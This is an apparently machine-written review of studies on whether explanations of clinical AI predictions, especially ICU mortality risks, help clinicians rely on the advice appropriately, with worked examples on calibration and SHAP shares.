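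The abstract does not mention any wrong advice, and the results by seniority and department do not separate good advice from bad. The higher weight of advice therefore shows that the explanations were more persuasive, but not that clinicians relied on the advice more appropriately.

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the form of an explanation also affected how often participants agreed with the system's advice. They agreed with 76% of the advice when the system explained it with examples and 63% when it showed how much each feature had contributed.

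### Drug and fluid doses in sepsis

ICU doctors who saw a model's recommended doses changed their prescriptions, but adding an explanation made almost no further difference. Nagendran and colleagues compared the doses that different doctors chose for the same patients, so they did not have to ask any doctor to choose a dose before seeing the recommendation. The table shows how much the average dose differed from the average among doctors who saw only the patient's data.

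| What else the doctors saw | Difference in fluid (mL per hour) | Difference in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Doses given by other doctors | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI recommendation | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

These figures ignore direction, so 50 mL more and 50 mL less both count as 50. Chance differences between groups of doctors therefore add to the total instead of cancelling out, and may account for part of the 85 or 90 mL. Comparing the last two rows is more informative because chance should inflate both by about the same amount, and this comparison suggests that the explanation added nothing.

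That may be due to the kind of explanation, which showed doctors the five measurements in which the patient was most typical of the group the model had assigned that patient to. As in Sivaraman and colleagues' study, this helps explain why the model chose the group, but not why it recommended the dose. Some of Nagendran and colleagues' participants also found the listed measurements physiologically implausible. The recommendation alone may also have already persuaded every doctor who was open to persuasion.

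Doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5 on average, and those who gave higher ratings did not choose doses closer to the AI's. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to assess explanations. The result supports their caution but doesn't prove that doctors misjudge their own behaviour. Each doctor saw only about three cases with an explanation in the main experiment, too few to measure precisely how much explanations influenced that doctor, and a noisy measure makes any real correlation look weaker. A doctor could also find an explanation useful because it gave them a reason to reject the AI's dose.

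### Ten clinicians estimating gestational age

The average effect of an explanation can hide large differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Each judged 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first stage, saw the model's estimate in the second, and saw both the estimate and an explanation in the third. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and matched them with similar parts of earlier images.

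The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added. Weight of advice was 0.65 without the explanation and 0.71 with it. Neither difference between having the estimate alone and having the explanation too was statistically significant, and practice could have contributed to both, since the explanation always came last.

Nicolson and colleagues also developed a measure of appropriate reliance for numerical estimates. They count a clinician as relying on the model if the clinician's second estimate is closer to the model's than the first was. They then check whether the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first.

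| | The model was closer to the truth | The clinician was at least as close |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician moved towards the model | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| Clinician did not move towards it | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without the explanation and 69.2% with it, again not a significant difference. With this measure, researchers don't need to decide how large an error makes advice "wrong". But it treats a move of one day like a move of five weeks, and people who estimate the same image twice would often land closer to the model's estimate by chance. It also checks only whether moving towards the model's estimate was justified, not whether the new estimate was better, and a clinician who moves in the right direction can overshoot.

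After seeing the explanations, six clinicians became more accurate and four became less accurate. The changes in error ranged from a decrease of 7.1 days to an increase of 4.6 days. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. The second clinician said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and their error rose by 4.4 days.

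No characteristic that the researchers recorded beforehand, such as experience or attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit, though a study of ten people could have detected only a very strong relationship. But clinicians who later called the explanations helpful tended to have improved (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and the change in error). This seems to contradict Nagendran and colleagues, but they compared ratings with how closely doctors followed the advice, while Nicolson and colleagues compared them with accuracy.

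### Appropriate reliance on a mortality prediction

Nicolson and colleagues' measure does not transfer directly to mortality, because estimates of a fetus's age can be compared with its true age, while estimates of a patient's risk of death can only be compared with whether the patient died. Suppose a doctor raises the estimated risk from 30% to 38% after seeing the model's estimate of 46%. The change counts as appropriate if the patient dies, because the model was closer to the outcome, but as overreliance if the patient lives, even though the doctor had the same information and reasoned in the same way.

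Researchers can avoid this by scoring estimates across many patients. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with death counted as 1 and survival as 0. If 46 of 100 patients like this one die, an estimate of 30% scores 0.0256 worse than the best estimate, 46%, while an estimate of 38% scores 0.0064 worse. If 30 of the 100 die, the doctor's original estimate of 30% was right, and moving to 38% makes the score 0.0064 worse. These differences are small compared with the effect of chance on who lives, so a study needs many patients to detect them.

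The accuracy of clinicians' first estimates also matters. Depauw, Bogaert and colleagues (2022), in *PREMIUMS*, asked doctors and nurses in a Belgian ICU to predict deaths among their own patients. Their average prediction for death in the ICU was 15.1%, but 8.5% died there. Staff who overestimate the risk of death would benefit from moving their estimates towards those of a well-calibrated model. An explanation that discouraged this would do harm, even if it made them think more carefully.

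### Survival predictions and admission to intensive care

The experiment closest to ICU mortality found no benefit from an explanation, but the explanation it used was meaningless. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (2023), Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues asked 32 anaesthesia and intensive care doctors in Vienna to review the records of 59 critically ill patients on ordinary wards. The doctors estimated each patient's chance of survival if admitted to intensive care, saw a computed estimate, and then estimated again. They then chose between intensive care and palliative care, assuming that the pandemic had made resources scarce.

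The doctors believed they were using two AI systems, one with explanations and one without. Both showed the same survival figures, which came from a score for COVID-19 patients. The explanation was a chart of influential factors, some of them fictional, with randomly generated values.

The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the explanation and 0.35 without it (p = 0.115). Doctors did not change their estimate in 30% of cases, and in the rest they typically moved halfway toward the system's prediction. The explanation was made up, and some doctors questioned the factors on its chart, so a faithful one might have had more influence. At least seven months later, doctors who remembered the systems rated their trust in the one with explanations at a median of 7 out of 10, compared with 4 for the other. Memories that old are weak evidence, but they suggest that people may trust a system more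 when it gives explanations, even made-up ones.

Doctors in this study seemed to know how much the software had influenced them. Their ratings of its influence correlated strongly with their weight of advice (r = 0.81). Nagendran and colleagues had instead asked how useful the explanation was. A clinician may know that a prediction changed their mind without knowing whether its explanation contributed.

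Doctors' admission decisions closely followed their final survival estimates. Laxar and colleagues calculated that a doctor had a 50% chance of admitting a patient whose chance of survival they estimated at 50.6%, and that each additional percentage point multiplied the odds of admission by 1.16. The advice moved estimates by a median of 4 points. If the estimate determined the decision, a 4-point increase near the midpoint would raise the chance of admission from 50% to about 64%. This may overstate the effect, because a doctor's general impression of the patient influences both the estimate and the decision. The researchers did not compare admission decisions between the two systems, so we can't tell from this study whether the explanation changed those decisions.

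### Goals-of-care discussions

A 46% risk of death could support several decisions, unlike advice to give a particular dose. The team might look for a treatable cause, arrange closer monitoring, or hold a goals-of-care discussion, in which they talk to the patient or family about which treatments the patient would want. No published study appears to have tested whether explaining an ICU mortality prediction makes such discussions more likely. The nearest studies used predictions without comparing explanations, and none involved intensive care patients.

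In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (2025), Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues showed 51 American oncologists three vignettes of advanced lung cancer, then a survival prediction from a hypothetical model. The share of accurate life-expectancy estimates rose from 54.9% to 75.8%. But only 1.3% of recommendations about advance care planning and 0.7% of those about palliative care changed.

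Both results are less informative than they look. The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it was within a third of a benchmark, and when the model gave a number of months, its range was centred on the same benchmark, so doctors who copied the model became accurate by definition. Decisions could barely change in the poor-prognosis cases, where the prediction was most relevant, because oncologists already recommended advance care planning for 98% of them and palliative care for 94.1%.

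Alerts in real hospitals have had larger effects. *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested alerts telling doctors at one American hospital which patients had a high predicted risk of dying or entering hospice within 30 days. Doctors documented goals-of-care discussions with 60% of these patients, compared with 16% of similar patients at other hospitals. Before the alerts began, the figures were 16% and 11%. The alerts also encouraged doctors to have these discussions, so the reminder may have mattered more than the prediction.

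Doctors can agree with a prediction without acting on it. In *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions*, Mahendraker, Gutierrez-Asis and colleagues (2024) sent hospital doctors predictions about 42 patients. The doctors agreed that all 42 were at risk, but planned a goals-of-care discussion or palliative care consultation for only nine, compared with four of 42 in an earlier group. The researchers report p < 0.001 for this difference, but a standard test on these numbers gives about 0.13, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

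One reason may be that the decision depends on much more than risk. In a survey reported in *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer*, clinicians judged 100 of 171 high-risk patients suitable for a conversation about goals in the coming week. The average predicted risk was 67% for those patients and 64% for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. A clinician may decide against a conversation that week because the patient has already had one or because a treatment needs time to work. More discussions are not always better, so researchers should also check whether each one was timely and reflected what the patient wanted.

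A study of ICU mortality explanations should record what clinicians decide to do next as well as their estimate of the risk. A doctor who keeps their estimate at 30% has a weight of advice of 0, but may notice low urine output in the explanation and check for a blocked catheter. Another may move their estimate to 46% without changing the patient's care. Researchers could compare the actions of clinicians who see only the prediction with those of clinicians who also see the explanation, then have independent clinicians judge whether each action was appropriate. Trials with deliberately wrong advice, such as *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, already measure decisions about unsafe doses, but for a mortality prediction the researchers would first have to agree on which decisions the risk should affect.

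## Testing explanations on wrong and poorly calibrated predictions

An explanation can describe a model accurately and make medical sense even when the model's prediction is far too high or too low. To test whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by such predictions, researchers have to include wrong predictions in their studies. Few have done this with mortality predictions, so most of the evidence comes from studies of diagnosis and treatment.

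### How a sound explanation can accompany a bad number

Suppose that 23 of every 100 patients like the invented 78-year-old die. The model's prediction of 46% is then twice the true risk. In log-odds, the prediction is −0.16 and the true value is −1.21, so the prediction is 1.05 too high.

Suppose also that the model is 1.05 too high for every patient. An error of about that size would arise if developers trained the model in a hospital where 24% of patients died, and a unit where 10% die then adopted it. (This assumes that patients who die look alike in both places, as do those who survive.) A corrected model would subtract the error:

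g(x) = f(x) − 1.05

SHAP calculates the shares from changes in the expected output. If revealing an input moves that output from a to b in the original model, the same step moves it from a − 1.05 to b − 1.05 in the corrected model, so the change is b − a in both. The error cancels whichever inputs SHAP has already revealed, so all five shares stay the same and only the average output changes.

The middle column of the table shows this correction. The last column shows a different fault that would also turn 23% into 46%. With this fault, the model's average prediction is right, but the model exaggerates every difference between patients.

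| | Model as displayed | Corrected for a constant shift | Corrected for exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | −1.99 (12%) | −3.04 (5%) | −1.99 (12%) |
| Lactate | +0.65 | +0.65 | +0.28 |
| Urine output | +0.48 | +0.48 | +0.20 |
| Age | +0.42 | +0.42 | +0.18 |
| Norepinephrine | +0.38 | +0.38 | +0.16 |
| Oxygen saturation | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Output | −0.16 (46%) | −1.21 (23%) | −1.21 (23%) |

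A clinician who sees only the bars can't detect the constant shift, because correcting it would leave the bars unchanged. Exaggeration makes the bars too long, but they keep their order and relative lengths. If the software always stretches the longest bar to fill the available space, the chart looks the same in all three columns. Bars in percentage points would shrink after either correction, but the clinician has no corrected chart to compare with the original.

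The average output is the only part of the explanation that could reveal a constant shift. A display could show the model's average predicted risk beside the unit's actual death rate, and a large gap would be a reason for suspicion. Developers should calculate this average from the predicted probabilities, because averaging the log-odds and converting the result to a percentage gives a different figure.

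The doctor who began at 30%, saw the prediction of 46% and settled on 38% went from overestimating the risk by 7 points to overestimating it by 15. A more persuasive explanation would have increased the error, even if every statement in it was accurate.

### Errors that leave a trace

Some errors do show up in the explanation, as with the lactate of 48 typed instead of 4.8.

A model can also rely on something that has no medical effect. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of in-hospital death that Deasy and colleagues trained on a public ICU database without first selecting the variables. Closer inspection showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death. The visit may predict death well in the hospital that supplied the data, since staff or families tend to call a priest when they expect the patient to die. In a hospital with different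 customs, the same model could badly misjudge who is at risk. A clinician who saw "priest's visit" on a list of factors would probably spot the problem.

Staff expectations can enter a model in less obvious ways. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, point out that early decisions to limit care are associated with death, and that a mortality prediction may partly reflect those decisions if the chart records them. A doctor could then mistake the prediction for independent support for a judgement the team had already made. An explanation could reveal this only if it named the relevant chart entry.

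Missing information is harder to notice. In the Pittsburgh example, the explanation could not include the drugs that lowered the sedated child's coma score, so the clinician would have to remember them.

In CLIX-M, Brankovic and colleagues advise developers to compare the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions, using their frequencies, means and standard deviations. They warn that the two sets of contributors may overlap. High lactate, for example, could be a leading factor both for patients who die as predicted and for patients who survive despite a prediction of death. The explanation of a single prediction is therefore weak evidence about whether that prediction is right.

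### Three ICU clinicians review 72 predictions

Bao and colleagues ran the closest test on mortality, though their predictions came from the emergency department. Their system, Decision2Care, processes a patient's records one at a time, selects the next record and estimates the risk of death eight hours after arrival. Three ICU clinicians at a German university hospital judged its predictions for 72 American patients with conditions such as sepsis, brain haemorrhage and kidney injury.

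The clinicians first made their own predictions from all the available records. They then saw which records the system had read and in what order, how it had weighed its options at each step, and what it predicted. They rated the prediction's plausibility from 1 ("implausible given the data") to 5 ("fully consistent with the data"), where 3 meant they disagreed with the prediction but found it defensible. They did not know whether the patient had died.

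The researchers deliberately chose many cases with wrong predictions. In 33 of the 72 cases, the prediction about survival to 90 days was wrong. The system had predicted survival for 19 patients who died and death for 14 who lived. The clinicians still rated the prediction 3 or higher in 182 of their 216 reviews, and the mean rating was 3.74.

Bao and colleagues did not report separate ratings for correct and wrong predictions, but their totals give a minimum for how often clinicians rated wrong predictions as defensible. Three clinicians each reviewed 33 wrong predictions, for a total of 99 reviews. Across all predictions, correct and wrong, only 34 reviews had a rating below 3. Even if all 34 were for wrong predictions, the clinicians rated wrong predictions as defensible in at least 65 of the 99 reviews (66%). If they could not tell correct predictions from wrong ones, the expected number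 would be about 83.

Many of those ratings may have been reasonable. In 20 of the 33 cases, at least two of the three clinicians had made the wrong prediction themselves, and one patient's outcome can't show whether the estimate of risk was good. For the same reason, the review provides little evidence about calibration. Bao and colleagues compared the system with the clinicians by AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration, and they state that their thresholds for mortality prediction still need validation in the population where a hospital would use them.

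The clinicians also differed a good deal from one another.

| Clinician | AUROC of own 90-day predictions | Mean plausibility rating given | Predictions rated at least defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.655 | 3.90 | 67 of 72 |
| 2 | 0.741 | 3.21 | 50 of 72 |
| 3 | 0.637 | 4.10 | 65 of 72 |

The clinician who predicted deaths best gave the lowest ratings, and the one who predicted them worst gave the highest. With only three clinicians, this could easily be chance, but it would also be expected if better judges find more to object to. A study that recruited only people like Clinician 3 would report that the system's predictions were highly plausible.

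The clinicians always saw the predictions with the record of how the system had reached them, so the record's effect on their ratings is unknown. The review shows that clinicians can find wrong predictions defensible, but it does not show that the explanations caused this.

### Biased advice in acute respiratory failure

Jabbour and colleagues tested how explanations affect clinicians' judgments when a model's predictions are biased. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each participant saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had made systematically biased. A random half also saw image highlights showing what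 the model had relied on.

Without any model, the participants' diagnostic accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions did serious harm, and the explanations did not clearly reduce it. The estimated reduction was 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. That interval ranges from a small additional harm to a benefit that would undo more than half of the damage. The experiment therefore does not rule out a protective effect, and it gives no sign that the explanations made the biased advice more persuasive.

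The result is discouraging because some of these errors were visible in the highlights. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the highlights marked irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood that the model was using bone density to diagnose pneumonia should have ignored its diagnosis. But highlights only show which parts of an image influenced the model, so viewers have to work out why. Some participants may have thought of a harmless reason, like the hypothetical radiologist who blames odd highlights on a patient's coughing.

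A list that named bone density in words might have worked better. It would still not reveal that a mortality model is 1.05 too high for everyone, because nothing in the model's explanation would look odd.

### Where doctors look when advice is unsafe

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, recorded the gaze of 19 ICU doctors in a simulated unit. The doctors prescribed treatment before and after seeing an AI recommendation, which was sometimes unsafe and came with four types of explanation.

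The doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong. But they did not look longer at any of the four explanations when the recommendations were unsafe. Doctors who said the explanations were useful had not spent more time looking at them.

An explanation can't help a doctor reject bad advice if the doctor doesn't consult it at that moment. Attention is an imperfect measure of whether a doctor used an explanation, though, since a doctor may take in a short one at a glance. A wrong mortality prediction may also be harder to notice than an unsafe dose. ICU doctors know the usual range of doses and can see that a recommendation falls outside it, but a predicted risk of 46% is ordinary for a very sick patient, so a doctor may not question it.

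Developers may be able to design explanations that prompt people to recheck the evidence. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* argues that researchers can't tell from a final decision whether someone returned to the original image. It reports that explanations users can verify encourage them to check a chest X-ray. Checking is a step towards catching an error, but researchers also have to count how many errors people catch.

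### When an explanation makes wrong advice more persuasive

The clearest evidence of harm comes from people without medical training. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes an experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which lay people and primary care doctors diagnosed skin conditions from images. Some participants saw only an AI system's prediction, while others also saw a language model's written explanation or images of similar conditions.

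When the prediction was correct, the written explanation improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the prediction alone or the similar images did. When the prediction was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanation and by 14.6% with the prediction alone. The explanation made people follow the prediction more, whether it was right or wrong. It also tended to make them more confident, even in wrong answers.

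The doctors' accuracy, by contrast, improved by 17.7% with the written explanation and 25.8% with the prediction alone, though this difference was not statistically significant. They were also harder to persuade when an explanation conflicted with their own judgement.

How well clinical training protects people from persuasive explanations may depend on the task. A doctor who reads that a mole has an irregular border can check by looking at the mole. But if an explanation attributes a 46% risk of death to high lactate and low urine output, the doctor can confirm both measurements and still not know whether 46% is right. In that respect, an experienced doctor judging a mortality prediction may be in much the same position as a lay person judging a skin image.

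In a study of antidepressant selection, clinicians' training did not prevent wrong recommendations from making their choices less accurate. For *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues gave 220 clinicians written cases of major depression, some with a recommended drug and one of several kinds of explanation. They counted a choice as accurate if it agreed with a panel of experts. The recommendations did not significantly improve accuracy overall, and wrong ones significantly reduced it when they came with a brief, easily understood explanation.

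That reduction was relative to clinicians choosing alone, so the wrong recommendation may have caused most of it. Even so, the explanations did not prevent it, although they were brief and clear. The Dresden physicians who rejected a simple rule for ventilator settings similarly feared that users would mistake understanding an easy explanation for fully understanding the model.

Greater trust doesn't always lead to worse decisions. In both Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis study and the Vienna study, clinicians gave higher ratings to the system with explanations but did not follow its advice more closely. Researchers who measured only trust could therefore wrongly predict harm or fail to detect it.

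### Quick agreement and confirmation bias

Explanations may also discourage clinicians from reconsidering a judgement when a model's output matches it. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues looked for this confirmation bias. Twenty-three health professionals used the CORONET tool to help decide whether to admit or discharge ten invented cancer patients with COVID-19. CORONET scores the likely severity of COVID-19 from 0 to 3 and recommends admission for scores above 1.

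For the first five patients, participants saw only the score and the recommendation. For the other five, they also saw a SHAP chart and a plot of earlier patients. The table gives the median time per decision.

| | Score alone | Score with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Participant agreed with the tool | 48 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Participant disagreed with the tool | 61 seconds | 84 seconds |

Participants agreed with the tool faster when they had an explanation, even though they had more to read (p = 0.04). Wysocki and colleagues suggest that a supporting explanation reassured people about a decision they had already made. Participants who disagreed with the tool took longer when they had an explanation, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17).

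The evidence for confirmation bias is indirect. Every participant saw the explained cases last, so practice could explain the quicker agreement. The tool was also right about eight of the ten patients, so agreeing quickly was usually harmless. To demonstrate the bias, researchers would need to ask for a decision before showing the tool's advice, then test whether people overlook a planted error more often when the explanation supports their first answer.

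Testing explanations on wrong or poorly calibrated predictions would matter when a model predicts mortality. A doctor who already thinks the invented patient will probably die will see the high lactate and low urine output as confirmation, and may not ask whether the predicted risk is too high.

### Errors that explanations helped people to catch

More hopefully, fewer participants in the same study followed wrong advice when they saw an explanation. In two of the ten cases, CORONET wrongly recommended discharge because it considers only COVID-19 and not emergencies caused by cancer or its treatment. Of the 23 participants, 15 followed this advice when they saw only the score, and 11 did when they also saw the explanation.

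The difference of four people is too small to rely on. Because the same people judged both cases, the lowest p-value a standard test could give is 0.125. The cases also differed. One patient had kidney damage after chemotherapy and the other had recently had a course of it, and the second case may have been easier to recognise. Still, the difference is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if explanations simply made people more compliant, and the longer times for disagreement fit with some participants using the explanation to think the case through.

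In the *Nature Medicine* experiment, written explanations made the doctors' confidence correspond more closely to whether they were right. DHInsights reports that they were not necessarily more accurate but had a better sense of when to be cautious. A doctor who knows that a diagnosis is uncertain can order another test or ask a colleague, so knowing when to be cautious could prevent harm even if the first diagnosis is wrong.

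Explanations also help people find faults when they have time and know that something went wrong. Decision2Care makes diagnoses as well as mortality predictions, and it saves a record of every step. Among 546 emergency admissions, it was confident but wrong in four. Bao and colleagues used the records of those four cases to measure the system's confidence at each stage, and traced each error to one imaging report. In one case, an ultrasound report described findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflammation of the gallbladder, in a patient whose recorded diagnosis was pancreatitis. When the researchers removed the report from each case and repeated the diagnosis, the system was right in three of the four.

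This is a practical use for an explanation, but the researchers already knew the correct diagnoses. A doctor on duty wouldn't know which of a patient's reports to doubt, or whether to doubt any. Similarly, the people who discovered the priest's visit were examining a model, not using one with patients.

In the maze experiment, lay people rejected more wrong answers when the explanation made the mistake obvious. In each successful case, the explanation pointed to something people could check, such as a wall in a maze or an imaging report. For a mortality prediction, a clinician can check the measurements, their timing and whether a treatment accounts for them. But checking the probability requires outcomes from many other patients, which the usual explanations don't include.

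### Recording a judgement first

Clinicians who write down their own estimate before they see the model's can compare the two. A doctor who wrote 30% and then sees the model's 46% can ask why it is 16 points higher. Without a written estimate, the doctor might see 46%, find the explanation convincing and believe they would have said the same.

Several studies have used this procedure, but to measure how much predictions influence clinicians. In Vienna, doctors who had recorded a survival estimate still moved about halfway towards the system's figure when they revised their own. In the fetal age study, clinicians who had first estimated alone still sometimes moved towards a less accurate estimate from the model. Recording a judgement first therefore doesn't prevent overreliance, though it may reduce it. Neither study can show by how much, because neither had a group that saw the model's estimate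 from the start.

Research cited by Wysocki and colleagues gives some indirect support for having clinicians commit to their own estimate before they see the model's. In that research, making people think harder reduced their reliance on a model. But Wysocki and colleagues also cite a finding that people use explanations to justify what they had already decided, so a clinician who has committed to a wrong estimate may hold on to it when the model is right. Researchers should therefore test the procedure on correct predictions too, and count it as a success only if clinicians reject more bad advice without rejecting much more good advice.

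### Showing calibration and uncertainty

An explanation of one prediction can't reveal poor calibration, so a display could report calibration directly. For the invented patient, it might read, "Of the last 100 patients in this unit with a predicted risk of 40% to 50%, 23 died." A doctor who saw this would have good reason to keep their estimate below 38%, whatever the bars in the explanation showed.

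A unit needs enough patients to show that a model is poorly calibrated. With 23 deaths among 100 patients, the 95% interval for the true death rate runs from about 16% to 32%, which excludes the model's prediction of 46%. With 5 deaths among 20 patients, it runs from about 11% to 47%, so a small unit could not rule out that the model was right. A hospital could combine data from several units, but the model may be well calibrated in one and poorly calibrated in another.

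CORONET's explanation included something similar. Its plot showed every patient in the data used to develop the tool, arranged by predicted score and coloured by outcome, with a star marking the current patient. On close inspection, it showed that some patients who died had scores below the threshold for admission. Yet 13 of the 23 participants reported no change in how well they understood when and why the tool made wrong recommendations, and about four felt they understood it less. Participants saw the plot together with the SHAP chart, so we can't tell what effect the plot had by itself. The plot also described the tool's past performance across a whole cohort, while the two errors arose from emergencies outside the tool's scope.

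A model can report its uncertainty and still be poorly calibrated. It might predict 46%, with a range of 40% to 52%. If the model is 1.05 too high in log-odds for everyone, the whole range is too high, and its narrowness makes the error look more credible. Nearly all the participants in Wysocki and colleagues' study wanted to know the model's uncertainty, but CORONET did not report it, so the study couldn't test whether it would help. Wysocki and colleagues cite earlier work in which showing uncertainty made people trust a model more and follow it more often, which would be useful only when that trust was warranted.

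Developers can also use uncertainty to decide when the model should give no advice. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared doctors with a model that detects acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, on chest X-rays. The doctors were more accurate than the model on X-rays for which the model's predictions were uncertain, and the model was often more accurate when the doctors were unsure. Having the model read each X-ray first and passing the uncertain ones to doctors gave better results than either alone.

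Bao and colleagues simulated the same idea for diagnosis. Decision2Care kept the 269 of 546 cases in which its confidence was at least 0.70, and it was right about 265 of them. It would have sent the rest to a clinician, including 67 of its 71 errors. No clinician reviewed those cases, so the simulation doesn't show how many of the errors people would have corrected.

Leaving uncertain cases to clinicians works when the model is less confident about the cases it gets wrong. It would miss a constant shift in predicted risk, which affects confident and unconfident predictions alike. The surest remedy for such a shift, which requires nothing of clinicians at the bedside, is to recalibrate the model before they use it and recheck its calibration as patients and treatments change.

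### Showing counterevidence

A display can also include reasons to doubt the prediction. SHAP charts already do this to some extent, because they show factors that lowered the predicted risk as well as those that raised it. Jang and colleagues' language model, TRIAGE, goes further by generating arguments for both survival and death.

Clinicians rated TRIAGE's two-sided rationales about as highly for medical correctness as one-sided ones, but Jang and colleagues did not test whether seeing both sides helped anyone reject a wrong prediction. Sivaraman and colleagues' chart of alternative treatments may have led clinicians to consider more possibilities, but it is unknown whether their decisions were any better.

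Counterevidence drawn from the model's own inputs can miss the reason a prediction is wrong. CORONET's SHAP chart showed which factors favoured admission and which favoured discharge, but it could not show a cancer emergency because the tool had no input for one. For the invented patient, the only factor against a high risk is the oxygen saturation, with a share of −0.10. A doctor could study it carefully and still not learn that the true risk is 23%.

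More useful counterevidence would come from outside the model. For example, staff could be told that the model overestimated risk in last year's patients, or that it has no information about sedation. Such warnings are easy to add, but staff may stop reading one that appears beside every patient. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the irrelevant highlights on the screen were already evidence against the biased model, but they did not clearly help. A plain sentence might work better, but this needs to be tested.

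### Varying calibration and explanation together

None of these studies varied both calibration and explanation for ICU mortality predictions. Jabbour and colleagues came closest by testing a good and a bad model, each with and without explanations. However, their participants made diagnoses, and the bad model was biased in ways its explanations could reveal.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to set up, because adding a constant to a model's log-odds output doesn't change the SHAP shares. Researchers could take a well-calibrated mortality model and create a second version by adding 1.05 to its log-odds output. Two groups of clinicians could then see the same SHAP bars beside different predictions, while two more groups would see the predictions without the bars.

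In a hypothetical case, clinicians first estimate a 30% risk of death for a patient whose true risk is 23%. They move their estimate 40% of the way to the model's prediction when they see only the prediction, and 60% of the way when they also see the explanation.

| Prediction shown | Final estimate without explanation | Final estimate with explanation | Effect of the explanation on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
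| 23% (well calibrated) | 27.2% | 25.8% | 1.4 points smaller |
| 46% (too high) | 36.4% | 39.6% | 3.2 points larger |

The explanation is equally persuasive in both rows. It helps when the model is well calibrated and does harm when it isn't. The harm is more than twice as large as the benefit because the wrong prediction is further from the clinicians' initial estimates. Researchers who tested only the well-calibrated model would see only the benefit and recommend the explanation.

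If clinicians instead gave less weight to the shifted prediction when they saw the bars, the explanation would be protecting them in a way that the bars alone can't account for. They might, for example, compare the measurements with patients they remember and decide that such patients usually survive. Researchers could find out by asking some clinicians to think aloud.

Another group could see false bars, to test whether clinicians read them at all. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers made false explanations by shuffling which contribution belonged to which feature. Experts then checked that none of the results matched a plausible but rare clinical situation. The doctors who used these explanations in ten cases did not know that the explanations were faulty. For the invented patient, shuffling might give oxygen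 saturation the largest share and show high lactate as lowering the risk, while the shares still added up to 46%. If clinicians moved as far towards the prediction with these bars as with the real ones, they would be responding more to the presence of an explanation than to its content.

The experiment would need many participants, because detecting whether an explanation's effect depends on calibration takes about four times as many judgements as detecting a single effect of the same size. It would also need patients with a range of risks, because a shift of 1.05 in log-odds raises a 2% risk to only about 6% but a 23% risk to 46%. Researchers could then compare clinicians' average final estimates with the proportion of patients who died, to see whether an explanation had made the clinicians themselves better or worse calibrated.
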